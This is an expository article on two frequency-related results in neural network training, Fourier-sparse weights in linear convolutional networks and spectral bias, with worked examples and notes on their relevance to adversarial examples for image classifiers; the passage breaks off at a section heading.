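# Frequency-sparse weights and spectral bias in neural networks, and what each implies for adversarial vulnerability

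## What does "frequency" mean for an image, and what does it mean for a function?

Fourier analysis expresses a function as a sum of waves, some slow and some fast. Researchers who study neural networks apply it both to the images a network takes as input and to the function the network computes from them. Each use has led to a well-known result about training, the first called Fourier sparsity and the second called spectral bias or the frequency principle. The two results concern different quantities, though both are about "frequency" and readers often take them for versions of one fact. The difference affects what each can contribute to the study of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

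### Classifiers, and how training picks one

We can represent an image as a vector $x$ of pixel values. A greyscale image has one value per pixel, so a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, has 784 entries. A colour image has three values per pixel, so a photograph from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. A two-class classifier is a function $f$ that maps $x$ to one number, the score, whose sign gives the class. With ten classes there are ten scores, and we can study each separately.

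The simplest such function is linear:

$$f(x)=\beta\cdot x=\sum_p \beta[p]\,x[p].$$

The weight vector $\beta$ is the linear predictor. It has one entry per pixel, so one can display it as a picture, and that fact will matter below. (A constant term is common too. One can absorb it by giving every image an extra entry equal to 1.)

A neural network has many layers of weights with a nonlinear step between them. Without the nonlinear steps, the layers reduce to a single $\beta$, however many there are. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* that fully connected linear networks and linear convolutional networks (which slide a filter over the image, here a filter as wide as the image) can both represent every possible $\beta$. Depth and architecture therefore don't change what these networks can compute, but they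 can change which $\beta$ training arrives at.

Training usually means gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that lowers a loss, a measure of error on the training images. Large networks have many more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The procedure's preference among these solutions, with no explicit penalty to enforce it, is its implicit bias. In linear regression with more weights than examples, gradient descent ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. In logistic regression on linearly separable data, it ends at the separator with the widest margin. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, maximises a margin in a different norm.

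No finite $\beta$ minimises the logistic loss, because scaling up any separating $\beta$ lowers the loss further. The length of $\beta$ grows without limit during training, so statements about implicit bias concern the direction $\beta$ converges to.

### Margins and adversarial perturbations

The margin is the distance from the nearest training point to the decision boundary, the set of inputs with score zero. For a linear predictor, training images $x_i$ and labels $y_i=\pm1$, the Euclidean margin is

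$$\min_i \frac{y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i}{\lVert\beta\rVert_2}.$$

If one measures distance in another norm, the denominator becomes a different norm of $\beta$, the dual norm.

An attacker exploits small distances to the boundary. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as modified test samples that resemble the originals but change a model's predictions to the attacker's choices. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, give the formal version: an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ satisfies

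$$\operatorname{sign} f(x+\delta)\neq \operatorname{sign} f(x),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

for some chosen norm and budget $\varepsilon$. Two pixel norms dominate the literature. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and a bound on it limits the total change while leaving the attacker free to spend the whole budget on a few pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a bound on it lets the attacker alter every pixel at once by up to $\varepsilon$.

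Adding $\delta$ to the input of a linear predictor changes its score by exactly $\beta\cdot\delta$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to show why many small changes add up. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the most damaging perturbation changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$, with signs determined by the signs of the weights. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and the image has $n$ pixels, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the change to each one stays fixed. Their logistic regression model distinguished threes from sevens on MNIST with an error of 1.6%. This attack, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

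Frequency describes the pattern of this $\delta$. The signs of $\delta$ follow those of $\beta$, so the pattern of the attack depends on the pattern of the weights.

### Image frequency

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a 2026 text on smoothness in networks, defines frequency as how fast outputs change with inputs, and adds that for an image the inputs are pixel locations and the outputs are pixel values. An image, on this reading, is a function of position. For an image with $M$ rows, $N$ columns and $D=MN$ pixels, its discrete Fourier transform is

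$$\hat x[a,b]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{p=0}^{M-1}\sum_{q=0}^{N-1}x[p,q]\;e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ap}{M}+\frac{bq}{N}\right)}.$$

The coefficient $\hat x[a,b]$ measures how strongly the image contains a wave that completes $a$ cycles from top to bottom and $b$ cycles from left to right, and the pair $(a,b)$ is the image frequency. A uniformly grey image has a nonzero coefficient only at $(0,0)$. A sharp edge contributes to high frequencies. Indices past the halfway point wrap round, so in a row of 32 pixels index 31 is again a wave of one cycle. The fastest wave in that row has 16 cycles and alternates between light and dark pixels.

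The weights $\beta$ have one entry per pixel, so they have a Fourier transform too. This transform, $\hat\beta$, shows which image frequencies the predictor responds to. If $\hat\beta$ is zero at some frequency, adding a wave of that frequency to an image, at any amplitude, does not change the score.

### Function frequency

A classifier is also a function, but a function of the whole image, and one can take its Fourier transform as well. Following Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, write

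$$\tilde f(k)=\int f(x)\,e^{-ik\cdot x}\,dx,\qquad f(x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^D}\int \tilde f(k)\,e^{ik\cdot x}\,dk.$$

The integral runs over all possible images, which are points in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, whereas the sum for $\hat x$ runs over pixels. The function frequency $k$ measures how fast the output of $f$ oscillates as the input image changes. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls this "response frequency" and explains that the entry of $k$ for a given pixel measures how quickly $f$ changes with that pixel's intensity. Image frequency instead measures how quickly intensity changes from that pixel to its neighbours.

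The units differ accordingly. One counts image frequency in cycles per image width, and function frequency in radians per unit of distance between images. (Some authors put a $2\pi$ into the exponent and count cycles instead, which makes their numbers smaller by that factor.)

Image frequencies are also much easier to compute than function frequencies. A computer can find all the image frequencies of a picture in a moment, but for the function frequencies of an MNIST classifier, even a grid with only ten values per pixel would need $10^{784}$ evaluations. Experimenters therefore make partial measurements. Xu and colleagues, for instance, fix one direction in the space of images and look only at frequencies $k$ that point along it.

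### A function frequency is itself an image

Both definitions of frequency apply to the vector $k$. The dot product $k\cdot x$ requires $k$ to have one entry per pixel, like $x$ and $\beta$, so $k$ is itself shaped like an image. Its length $\lvert k\rvert$ determines how fast the wave $e^{ik\cdot x}$ oscillates as the image moves along $k$. The arrangement of its entries over the pixels determines what kind of change to the image produces the oscillation, and the discrete Fourier transform of $k$ shows which image frequencies that change contains. A low or high function frequency means a small or large $\lvert k\rvert$.

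We can see the difference between the two kinds of frequency by applying the same random shuffle of pixel positions to every image in a dataset and to $k$. Every product $k\cdot x$ stays the same, and so does the length of $k$, so the function frequency is unchanged. But the pattern of $k$ now looks something like static, and its original image frequencies are gone. Function frequency doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, and it would make equal sense if $x$ were a list of blood test results.

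Functions that depend on the image through a single product, $f(x)=g(v\cdot x)$ for some fixed pattern $v$, show the geometry most clearly. Write the one-variable function $g$ as a sum of waves and put $v\cdot x$ in place of its variable:

$$g(v\cdot x)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int \tilde g(s)\,e^{is\,(v\cdot x)}\,ds=\frac{1}{2\pi}\int \tilde g(s)\,e^{i(sv)\cdot x}\,ds.$$

Only the frequencies $k=sv$ appear, so the whole spectrum lies on the line through the origin in the direction of $v$. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, explain intuitively that such a function has no waves perpendicular to $v$ because it is constant in those directions. Each neuron in the first layer of a network is a function of this kind, so the spectrum of a network with one hidden layer of $w$ neurons lies on at most $w$ lines. Eldan and Shamir built on this to prove that a small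 network with two hidden layers can express some functions that a network with one hidden layer cannot, unless $w$ is exponentially large in the dimension.

On such a line the choice of $v$ fixes the pattern and $g$ fixes the lengths, and one can set them independently. Take greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels and two wave patterns, each scaled to length 1:

$$u[p,q]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1024}}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi q}{32}\right),\qquad v[p,q]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{1024}}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\cdot 15\,q}{32}\right).$$

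As images, $u$ is bright at the left and right edges and dark down the middle, while $v$ is a set of vertical stripes almost as fine as the pixels allow. Each has only two non-zero Fourier coefficients out of 1,024. These form a mirrored pair, as they do for any real-valued wave that is neither constant nor at the fastest frequency. The two patterns give four functions.

| | Slow image pattern $u$ (1 cycle per width) | Fast image pattern $v$ (15 cycles per width) |
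|---|---|---|
| **Function frequency 0** | $u\cdot x$: the score rises steadily as the edges brighten and the middle darkens | $v\cdot x$: the score rises steadily as fine stripes grow stronger |
| **Function frequency 50** | $\sin(50\,u\cdot x)$: the score swings up and down as the edges brighten and the middle darkens; $k=\pm50u$ | $\sin(50\,v\cdot x)$: the score swings up and down as fine stripes grow stronger; $k=\pm50v$ |

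The function in the bottom left cell, $\sin(50\,u\cdot x)$, depends only on a broad, smooth change of shading, the lowest image frequency apart from uniform grey, but it is very sensitive to that change. It runs through a full cycle when the image moves a distance $2\pi/50\approx0.126$ along $u$, which changes no pixel by more than about 0.0056, or one and a half grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image. Adding fine stripes $v$ has no effect on it, since $u\cdot v=0$. The function in the top right cell, $v\cdot x$, is the reverse case. It depends only on near-pixel-level detail, but it is linear, so it varies smoothly.

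In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) varied the two kinds of frequency separately. They perturbed the training labels of CIFAR-10 images by an amount that varied as $\sin(2\pi f\langle X,V\rangle)$, where $X$ is the image and $V$ is a fixed pattern of unit length, and measured how readily a network learned the perturbation. Changing $f$ alters the function frequency, and changing $V$ from one Fourier wave to another alters the image frequency. Rahaman and colleagues had earlier used label noise of the form $\sin(k\lVert x\rVert)$, where $k$ is a single number. This noise oscillates in every direction, so it has a function frequency but singles out no image pattern.

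### Why every linear function sits at function frequency zero

The top row of the table puts $u\cdot x$ and $v\cdot x$ at the same function frequency, and the same goes for $\beta\cdot x$ with any $\beta$ at all. The quickest way to see it is to write the linear function as a limit of sines:

$$\beta\cdot x=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{\sin(s\,\beta\cdot x)}{s}.$$

The sine on the right has function frequencies $\pm s\beta$, which shrink to the origin as $s$ goes to zero. The approximation is already good at $s=0.01$, where the right-hand side is 9.98 for a score of 10. The pattern of $\beta$ sets the direction from which the frequencies approach the origin, but the limit is the same for every pattern. A linear function grows without bound, so it has no ordinary Fourier transform. Rahaman and colleagues note that its transform must be read as a tempered distribution, a generalised function that can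 be concentrated at a single point, which for a linear function is $k=0$.

Two qualifications apply. Real images fill a bounded region, and within a bounded region a straight ramp does contain some slow waves. Suppose one weights the inputs by a Gaussian of width $\sigma$, the same in every direction (which real images are not). The transform of $\beta\cdot x$ then has a magnitude proportional to

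$$\lvert\beta\cdot k\rvert\;e^{-\sigma^2\lvert k\rvert^2/2},$$

which peaks at length $1/\sigma$ in the direction of $\beta$. With $\sigma=1$ the peak lies at length 1 for $u\cdot x$ and for $v\cdot x$ alike, against 50 for the two sines. So "zero" softens to "as low as the spread of the data allows", and the image frequencies of the weights still make no difference to it.

The statement also applies only to the score. The class label $\operatorname{sign}(\beta\cdot x)$ jumps at the decision boundary, so its spectrum includes arbitrarily high frequencies. That spectrum lies on the line through the origin and $\beta$, and it decays only in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. Whether a classifier has high function frequencies therefore depends on whether one transforms the score or the label.

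### Which frequency each result concerns

The two notions are often confused. Xu and colleagues warn in capital letters that their principle is not about image frequency, and He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, still found "wide misconceptions" about the two in the research community. Recent surveys describe spectral bias without this caveat. *Spectral methods* (2026) describes it as a tendency to learn the "low-frequency components of a target function" much faster than the high-frequency ones, which is correct, but readers could miss that the frequencies are those of the function.

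Gunasekar et al. proved that, under conditions on the data and on how training converges, gradient descent on a linear convolutional network with full-width filters favours a predictor $\beta$ made up of few image frequencies, which may be low or high. Rahaman et al. and Xu et al. found that neural networks fit a target's low function frequencies before its high ones.

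## Why do linear convolutional networks learn weights that are sparse in frequency?

Gunasekar and colleagues proved their result on Fourier sparsity for linearly separable data. The sparsity arises mostly because convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients separately at each frequency, and producing one large product takes less total weight than producing several medium-sized ones.

### The networks and the result

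For simplicity they treat an image as a single row of $D$ pixels, and they note that the results carry over directly to two dimensions. Each hidden layer also has $D$ units, which it computes from the layer before:

$$h_l[d]=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{k=0}^{D-1}w_l[k]\;h_{l-1}[(d+k)\bmod D],\qquad h_0=x.$$

The filter $w_l$ is as wide as the row (full-width) and wraps around at the end (a circular convolution). The last layer takes the inner product of $h_{L-1}$ with a weight vector $w_L$ and returns one score. A network of depth $L$ therefore has $L-1$ filters and one output layer, each with $D$ weights. In the fully connected network used for comparison, each layer is an arbitrary matrix.

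Gradient descent changes the weights $w_1,\dots,w_L$, never $\beta$ directly, so as to reduce the exponential loss $\sum_n e^{-y_n\beta\cdot x_n}$. For fully connected networks of any depth, $\beta$ converges in direction to the solution of

$$\min_\beta\lVert\beta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,\beta\cdot x_n\ge1\ \text{ for all } n.$$

This is the same widest-margin separator that logistic regression finds. For a convolutional network with two layers, the constraints stay as they are but the quantity to minimise becomes $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1=\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|$, the sum of the magnitudes of the Fourier coefficients. For depth $L$ it becomes

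$$\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}=\Big(\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}\Big)^{L/2},$$

and the conclusion is weaker. Gunasekar et al. prove only that $\beta$ converges in direction to a first-order stationary point of this problem, a point where no small permitted move lowers the penalty at a steady rate. Such a point need not be a minimum.

Minimising an $\ell_1$ norm is a standard way to get sparse solutions. If we take a minimiser for $N$ training images, fix the phases of its Fourier coefficients and vary only their magnitudes, the problem becomes a linear programme with $N$ constraints. This programme always has a solution with at most $N$ non-zero entries, so some minimiser uses at most $N$ frequencies, counting each mirrored pair as one. A 28 × 28 image has 394 distinct frequencies counted this way, so with 100 training images some minimiser has zero weight on at least 294 of them. With more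 than 394 images the bound gives no information, and any sparsity has to come from the particular data.

### From convolution to a penalty on frequencies

The $\ell_{2/L}$ penalty measures how large a network's weights must be to compute a given $\beta$. Deriving it takes three steps.

The first concerns what a convolution does to a wave. If we shift a wave along a circular row of pixels, only its phase changes. A convolution adds up shifted copies of its input with different weights, so it returns each wave multiplied by some number, and it never turns one frequency into another. In the notation above, the Fourier coefficient of $h_l$ at frequency $d$ is $\hat h_{l-1}[d]$ times the complex conjugate of $\hat w_l[d]$. Applying this layer by layer gives

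$$\hat\beta[d]=\hat w_1[d]\,\hat w_2[d]\cdots\hat w_L[d]\qquad\text{for every }d.$$

Each Fourier coefficient of the predictor is a product of $L$ numbers, one from each layer, and no two frequencies share any of these numbers. Researchers call a network with this structure a linear diagonal network. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the correspondence also holds during training, because a gradient step on the filters, once Fourier-transformed, is a gradient step on the diagonal network.

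The second step measures the size of the weights by the sum of their squares. The discrete Fourier transform, with the $1/\sqrt D$ scaling, preserves sums of squares, so

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert w_l\rVert_2^2=\sum_{d}\sum_{l=1}^{L}|\hat w_l[d]|^2.$$

Both the product and the total now split by frequency, and we can solve the problem for each $d$ separately.

The third step is to find, at one frequency, the $L$ numbers whose product has magnitude $|\hat\beta[d]|$ and whose squares have the smallest sum. The arithmetic mean of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

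$$\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}|\hat w_l[d]|^2\;\ge\;\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}|\hat w_l[d]|^2\Big)^{1/L}=|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}.$$

The two sides are equal when all layers contribute the same magnitude, $|\hat\beta[d]|^{1/L}$. Multiplying by $L$ and adding over frequencies gives the smallest sum of squared weights with which the network can compute $\beta$:

$$R(\beta)=L\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/L}.$$

A predictor with coefficients of magnitude 1 at two frequencies has the same Euclidean length as one with a single coefficient of magnitude $\sqrt2$, but it requires a larger sum of squared weights. In a two-layer network, the first requires a sum of 4 and the second 2.83. In a three-layer network, they require 6 and 3.78. The ratio is therefore 1.41 with two layers and 1.59 with three, and it approaches 2 as depth grows, because $R(\beta)/L$ approaches the number of frequencies in use.

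For fully connected networks the same calculation gives $R(\beta)=L\lVert\beta\rVert_2^{2/L}$. This depends only on the length of $\beta$, not its direction, and depth doesn't change which of two predictors has the smaller $R$.

### Why gradient descent leads to small weights

The weights grow without bound, as $\beta$ does, but Gunasekar et al. prove that the direction in which they grow satisfies the same equation as the smallest weights that achieve a margin of 1.

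The loss pushes $\beta$ along

$$z=\sum_n e^{-y_n\beta\cdot x_n}\,y_nx_n.$$

Suppose two training images, both with label $+1$, have scores of 10 and 12. The second image's weight in $z$ is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of the first's. When $\beta$ has doubled in length, the scores are 20 and 24, and that ratio is under 2%. Eventually only the images closest to the decision boundary matter, and $z$ settles into a fixed combination $\sum_n\alpha_ny_nx_n$ of them, with $\alpha_n\ge0$.

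From then on, every step adds to the weights a vector determined by $z$ and by the current direction of the weights. As the steps accumulate, the starting weights become a negligible part of the total, although they may already have influenced which way it points. The limiting direction must therefore agree with the direction of the updates. Up to scale, this gives

$$w=\nabla_wP(w)\sum_n\alpha_n\,y_nx_n,$$

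where $P$ is the map from weights to predictor. But this is also the first-order condition for minimising $\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ subject to $y_n\,P(w)\cdot x_n\ge1$. The match depends on the exponential tail of the loss, which singles out the nearest images, and on the fact that scaling all the weights scales $\beta$ by a fixed power (doubling every weight in an $L$-layer network multiplies $\beta$ by $2^L$).

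If training reached the smallest such weights, the resulting $\beta$ would minimize the penalty $R(\beta)$. Stationarity is a weaker property, and weights can be stationary even when the $\beta$ they produce is not stationary in the corresponding problem for $\beta$. Gunasekar et al. therefore proved stationarity for $\beta$ separately. In the two-layer case, the $\ell_1$ problem is convex, so every stationary point is a minimum and their proof gives the full result.

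### Four pixels

Take one training image with four pixels, $x=(2.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, and label $+1$. Its Fourier coefficients are $\hat x=(2,1,1,1)$. Frequency 0 is the uniform pattern, frequencies 1 and 3 are a mirrored pair with one cycle per row, and frequency 2 alternates from pixel to pixel, the fastest variation possible. The constraint is $\beta\cdot x\ge1$, or equivalently

$$2\hat\beta[0]+\hat\beta[1]+\hat\beta[2]+\hat\beta[3]\ge1$$

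when the coefficients are real, as they are in all the solutions below.

The fully connected network finds the shortest $\beta$ that satisfies this, $\beta=x/\lVert x\rVert_2^2=x/7$, which points in the same direction as $x$. The Fourier coefficients of $\beta$ are $(2,1,1,1)/7$, so it uses every frequency in the image, in the same proportions.

For the two-layer convolutional network, a unit of $|\hat\beta[d]|$ adds the same amount to $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ at every frequency, but it adds 2 to the score at frequency 0 and only 1 elsewhere. The solution with the smallest $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ therefore puts everything at frequency 0, with $\hat\beta=(\tfrac12,0,0,0)$ and $\beta=(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Its $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ is 0.5, against 0.71 for $x/7$. The uniform predictor has the larger Euclidean length, however, at 0.5 against 0.38 for $x/7$. Faghri and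 colleagues later showed that the choice of norm determines which perturbations a predictor resists best.

This might look like a preference for smooth patterns, so change the signs of two pixels and train on $x=(2.5,\,-0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.5)$ instead. Now $\hat x=(1,1,2,1)$, with the largest coefficient at frequency 2. The fully connected solution is again $x/7$, but the two-layer convolutional network now learns

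$$\beta=\tfrac14(1,\,-1,\,1,\,-1),$$

which contains only the highest frequency. Shuffling the entries of $\hat\beta$ leaves the penalty $\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|$ unchanged, so it favours neither low nor high frequencies. The training data determine which ones the predictor uses.

If we train on both images together, each with label $+1$, the minimiser is $\hat\beta=(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac13,0)$, and $\beta$ has the same values in pixels. With two training images, the weights use two frequencies, here the lowest and the highest.

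### What goes wrong with three layers

At depth three the penalty is $\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/3}$, which is not convex. For a single image with label $+1$, the condition that Gunasekar et al. use for a stationary point is that the margin constraint holds and that some $\alpha\ge0$ satisfies

$$\alpha\,\hat x[d]=\tfrac23\,|\hat\beta[d]|^{-1/3}\,e^{i\phi[d]}\qquad\text{wherever }\hat\beta[d]\neq0,$$

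where $\phi[d]$ is the phase of $\hat\beta[d]$. (If the image scores more than 1, $\alpha$ must be zero, which no non-zero $\beta$ allows.) There is no condition at all on frequencies where $\hat\beta[d]=0$.

For the first image, with $\hat x=(2,1,1,1)$, a predictor that uses only frequency 2 has $\hat\beta=(0,0,1,0)$ and $\beta=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$, and gives the image a score of exactly 1. The only equation to check is $\alpha\cdot1=\tfrac23$, at $d=2$, which holds for $\alpha=\tfrac23$. This predictor is therefore stationary even though it ignores the strongest frequency in the image.

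There is also a stationary predictor that uses every frequency. The condition requires $|\hat\beta[d]|$ to be proportional to $\hat x[d]^{-3}$, hence to $(\tfrac18,1,1,1)$. Scaling to a score of 1 gives $\hat\beta=(1,8,8,8)/26$. At frequencies 1, 2 and 3 the right-hand side is $\tfrac23(4/13)^{-1/3}\approx0.987$, so $\alpha\approx0.987$. At frequency 0 it is $\tfrac23(1/26)^{-1/3}\approx1.975$, which equals the required $2\alpha$. This predictor gives the smallest weight to the strongest frequency in the image.

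| Frequencies in use | $\hat\beta$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Smallest sum of squared weights, $3\sum_d\lvert\hat\beta[d]\rvert^{2/3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | $(\tfrac12,0,0,0)$ | $(1,1,1,1)/4$ | 0.42 | 1.89 |
| 2 only | $(0,0,1,0)$ | $(1,-1,1,-1)/2$ | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| All four | $(1,8,8,8)/26$ | $(25,-7,-7,-7)/52$ | 0.99 | 4.44 |

The first row is the global minimum of the penalty, and the second is only a local minimum. If we add a coefficient of 0.001 at frequency 0, we can reduce the one at frequency 2 by 0.002, which lowers $\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|^{2/3}$ by about 0.0013, but the new coefficient raises it by 0.01. The third row is the maximum of the penalty among predictors with non-negative Fourier coefficients and a score of 1, because the penalty is concave there. There are seven stationary points for this image, one for each way of choosing one or more of frequency 0, frequency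 2 and the mirrored pair.

In a two-layer network, the condition is $\alpha\hat x[d]=e^{i\phi[d]}$ at the frequencies the predictor uses and $|\alpha\hat x[d]|\le1$ at all others. Neither of the two predictors with larger penalties would satisfy it. Using frequency 2 alone requires $\alpha=1$, but then $\alpha\hat x[0]=2$ exceeds the bound. The dense predictor would need $\alpha$ to be both 1 and $\tfrac12$.

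One could hope that real training avoids the bad stationary points, and for one image we can work this out. Suppose the steps are very small and all layers start with the same filter, whose Fourier coefficients $a_d$ are positive. The layers then stay equal. Let $s$ be the accumulated push from the loss, the sum over steps of the step size times $e^{-\beta\cdot x}$. The coefficients follow

$$a_d(s)=a_d(0)\,e^{\hat x[d]\,s}\quad(L=2),\qquad \frac1{a_d(s)}=\frac1{a_d(0)}-\hat x[d]\,s\quad(L=3).$$

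With two layers, the frequency with the largest $\hat x[d]$ has the fastest exponential growth and overtakes the others whatever its starting value. With three layers, each coefficient would diverge at a finite value of $s$, namely $1/(\hat x[d]\,a_d(0))$. The first to diverge determines the direction of $\beta$, because the others remain finite. Suppose all layers start at a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the filter $(3,-1,1,-1)$, which has Fourier coefficients $(1,1,3,1)$. Frequency 2 diverges at $s=1/(3\epsilon)$, before frequency 0 would at $1/(2\epsilon)$, so the three-layer network converges to the alternating predictor in the second row of the table. Slightly different starting filters lead to the same result. A two-layer network with the same initialization still converges to the uniform predictor.

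The network reaches the dense predictor only if all the frequencies diverge at the same moment, and almost any change to the starting weights prevents this. So in this example a three-layer network nearly always learns a sparse predictor, but the starting weights help determine which frequency it uses, and it needn't be the one that minimises the penalty. Gunasekar et al. suspected that their general result about weights could be strengthened from stationary points to local minima. That would exclude the dense predictor here, but not the one that uses only frequency 2. They are also right that the penalty induces sparsity more aggressively as depth increases, but their theorem for deep networks does not guarantee a sparse $\beta$.

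### Assumptions, and networks closer to practice

Gunasekar et al. prove where training ends, assuming that the loss goes to zero, that the weights converge to a direction that separates the data with a positive margin, and that the gradient with respect to $\beta$ also converges in direction. For convolutional networks, they also assume that the phase of each Fourier coefficient of $\beta$ converges, even at frequencies whose share of $\beta$ vanishes. The results then hold for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights, given small enough steps. The proofs use the exponential loss, but Gunasekar et al. expect the same results for the logistic loss, which has the same tail.

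*A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) proves the $\ell_{2/L}$ result for a broader class of linear networks under fewer convergence assumptions. Yun et al. object that nobody can check such assumptions before training, and that gradient methods are known to miss the global minimum from some starting weights. Their proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and for deep networks it still guarantees only a stationary point. In regression with squared loss, the weights stay finite and the solution minimises a function of $\hat\beta$ that lies between a weighted $\ell_1$ norm and an $\ell_2$ norm. Smaller starting weights bring this function closer to the $\ell_1$ norm, so Fourier sparsity in regression requires a small initialisation.

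*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to the finite steps that gradient descent takes in practice, and to stochastic gradient descent. It covers diagonal networks with more than two layers, the form a full-width convolutional network takes in Fourier coordinates. The bias has the same form as under gradient flow, where the starting weights are a parameter, but with a modified version of those weights in their place. The modification depends on the step size and the whole path of training.

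*The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that, for generic data and starting weights, gradient flow converges to a critical point and does not collapse to the zero function. This result can't replace the assumptions above, because under the exponential and logistic losses no finite weights that separate the data are a critical point. It is relevant to losses that have a minimum at finite weights, such as squared error.

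The convolutional structure alone doesn't produce sparsity either. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) includes a single full-width linear convolution that learns to remove noise from images under a squared loss. Its gradient also separates by frequency. Setting that gradient to zero gives a coefficient of

$$\gamma_d=\frac{S_d}{\sigma^2+S_d},$$

where $S_d$ is the variance of the training images at frequency $d$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Every frequency that varies at all across the images gets a non-zero coefficient. This model has no product of layers, which is where the sparsity-inducing penalty came from.

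Gunasekar et al. name three ways in which practical networks differ from theirs, and regard filter width as the most significant. Their argument about weights still applies to a narrow filter, but its Fourier coefficients can no longer vary independently, so the calculation can't be done one frequency at a time. *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm* (Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar, 2021) studies two-layer networks with filters of any width and finds that at width 1 the penalty is the ordinary $\ell_2$ norm, which does not favour sparse predictors.

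They also allowed several filters in parallel and several input channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph. For greyscale inputs, the number of parallel filters makes no difference to the penalty at any width. For colour inputs with full-width filters, and enough of them, the penalty becomes

$$2\sum_d\Big(\sum_{c}|\hat\beta_c[d]|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $c$ runs over the colour channels. (The factor of 2 only sets the scale.) The predictor still pays for each frequency it uses, but once it uses a frequency in one colour, adding the other colours costs comparatively little.

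The other two differences are multiple outputs and nonlinear layers. A classifier with ten classes has a matrix of weights in place of $\beta$. For this case, Gunasekar et al. give results only for fully connected networks and leave the convolutional case open. Fully connected networks with two layers are biased towards a weight matrix with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), which favours low rank.

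For nonlinear networks, they expected a bias related to Fourier sparsity but not identical to it. Part of their argument extends to many of these networks. Lyu and Li later proved, for a broad class that includes many networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values by zero), that once gradient descent classifies all the training data correctly, the weights approach a stationary point of the same smallest-weights problem. That result describes the weights but, as Yun and colleagues point out, doesn't show which functions a particular architecture favours. The step from small weights to few frequencies relied on the whole network reducing to a product at each frequency, and this fails with ReLUs because they mix frequencies. Jagadeesan and colleagues tested ReLU networks on MNIST and found that the size of the learned weights did not depend on the number of filters, in line with their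 theory for linear networks. They did not test whether the ReLU networks used few frequencies.

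## Why do networks fit the low-frequency part of a target function first?

Gunasekar and colleagues worked out what solution a linear network reaches at the end of training. Spectral bias concerns the order in which a nonlinear network learns function frequencies during training. This order is easiest to see when the input is a single number, because we can then compute the Fourier transform of the network's output directly.

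### Fitting a sum of waves

Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce the function

$$g(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i),\qquad k_i=5,10,\dots,50,$$

from 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Here $k_i$ counts cycles across the interval. They trained for 80,000 steps with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and used all 200 points at every step so that random sampling could not affect the order of learning. Every 100 steps they measured how much of each wave the network's output contained, as a fraction of the amount in the target. They averaged the results over ten runs with different random phases $\varphi_i$. With all the amplitudes $A_i$ equal to 1, the network fitted the slow waves first and the fast ones last.

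In a second set of runs, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The squared error from an unfitted wave grows with the square of its amplitude, so the fastest wave now contributed 100 times as much to the initial loss as the slowest. The network still fitted the slow waves first, so differences in amplitude cannot explain the order.

Rahaman et al. also tested how well the fitted waves survive changes to the weights. They trained a network on waves of equal amplitude with 10 to 50 cycles, moved its weights a set distance in a random direction, measured the output, and averaged over 100 directions. As they increased the distance, the high-frequency waves deteriorated much sooner than the low-frequency ones. They conclude that the weights must be finely tuned to each other to produce a high-frequency wave, and that the settings that do so occupy only a small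 volume of weight space.

Some iterative methods fit high frequencies first. Xu and colleagues solved a one-dimensional Poisson equation, a standard equation in physics, with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, a classical iterative solver. The network fit the lowest of the solution's three prominent frequencies first, while the Jacobi method started with the highest.

### Measuring the order on images

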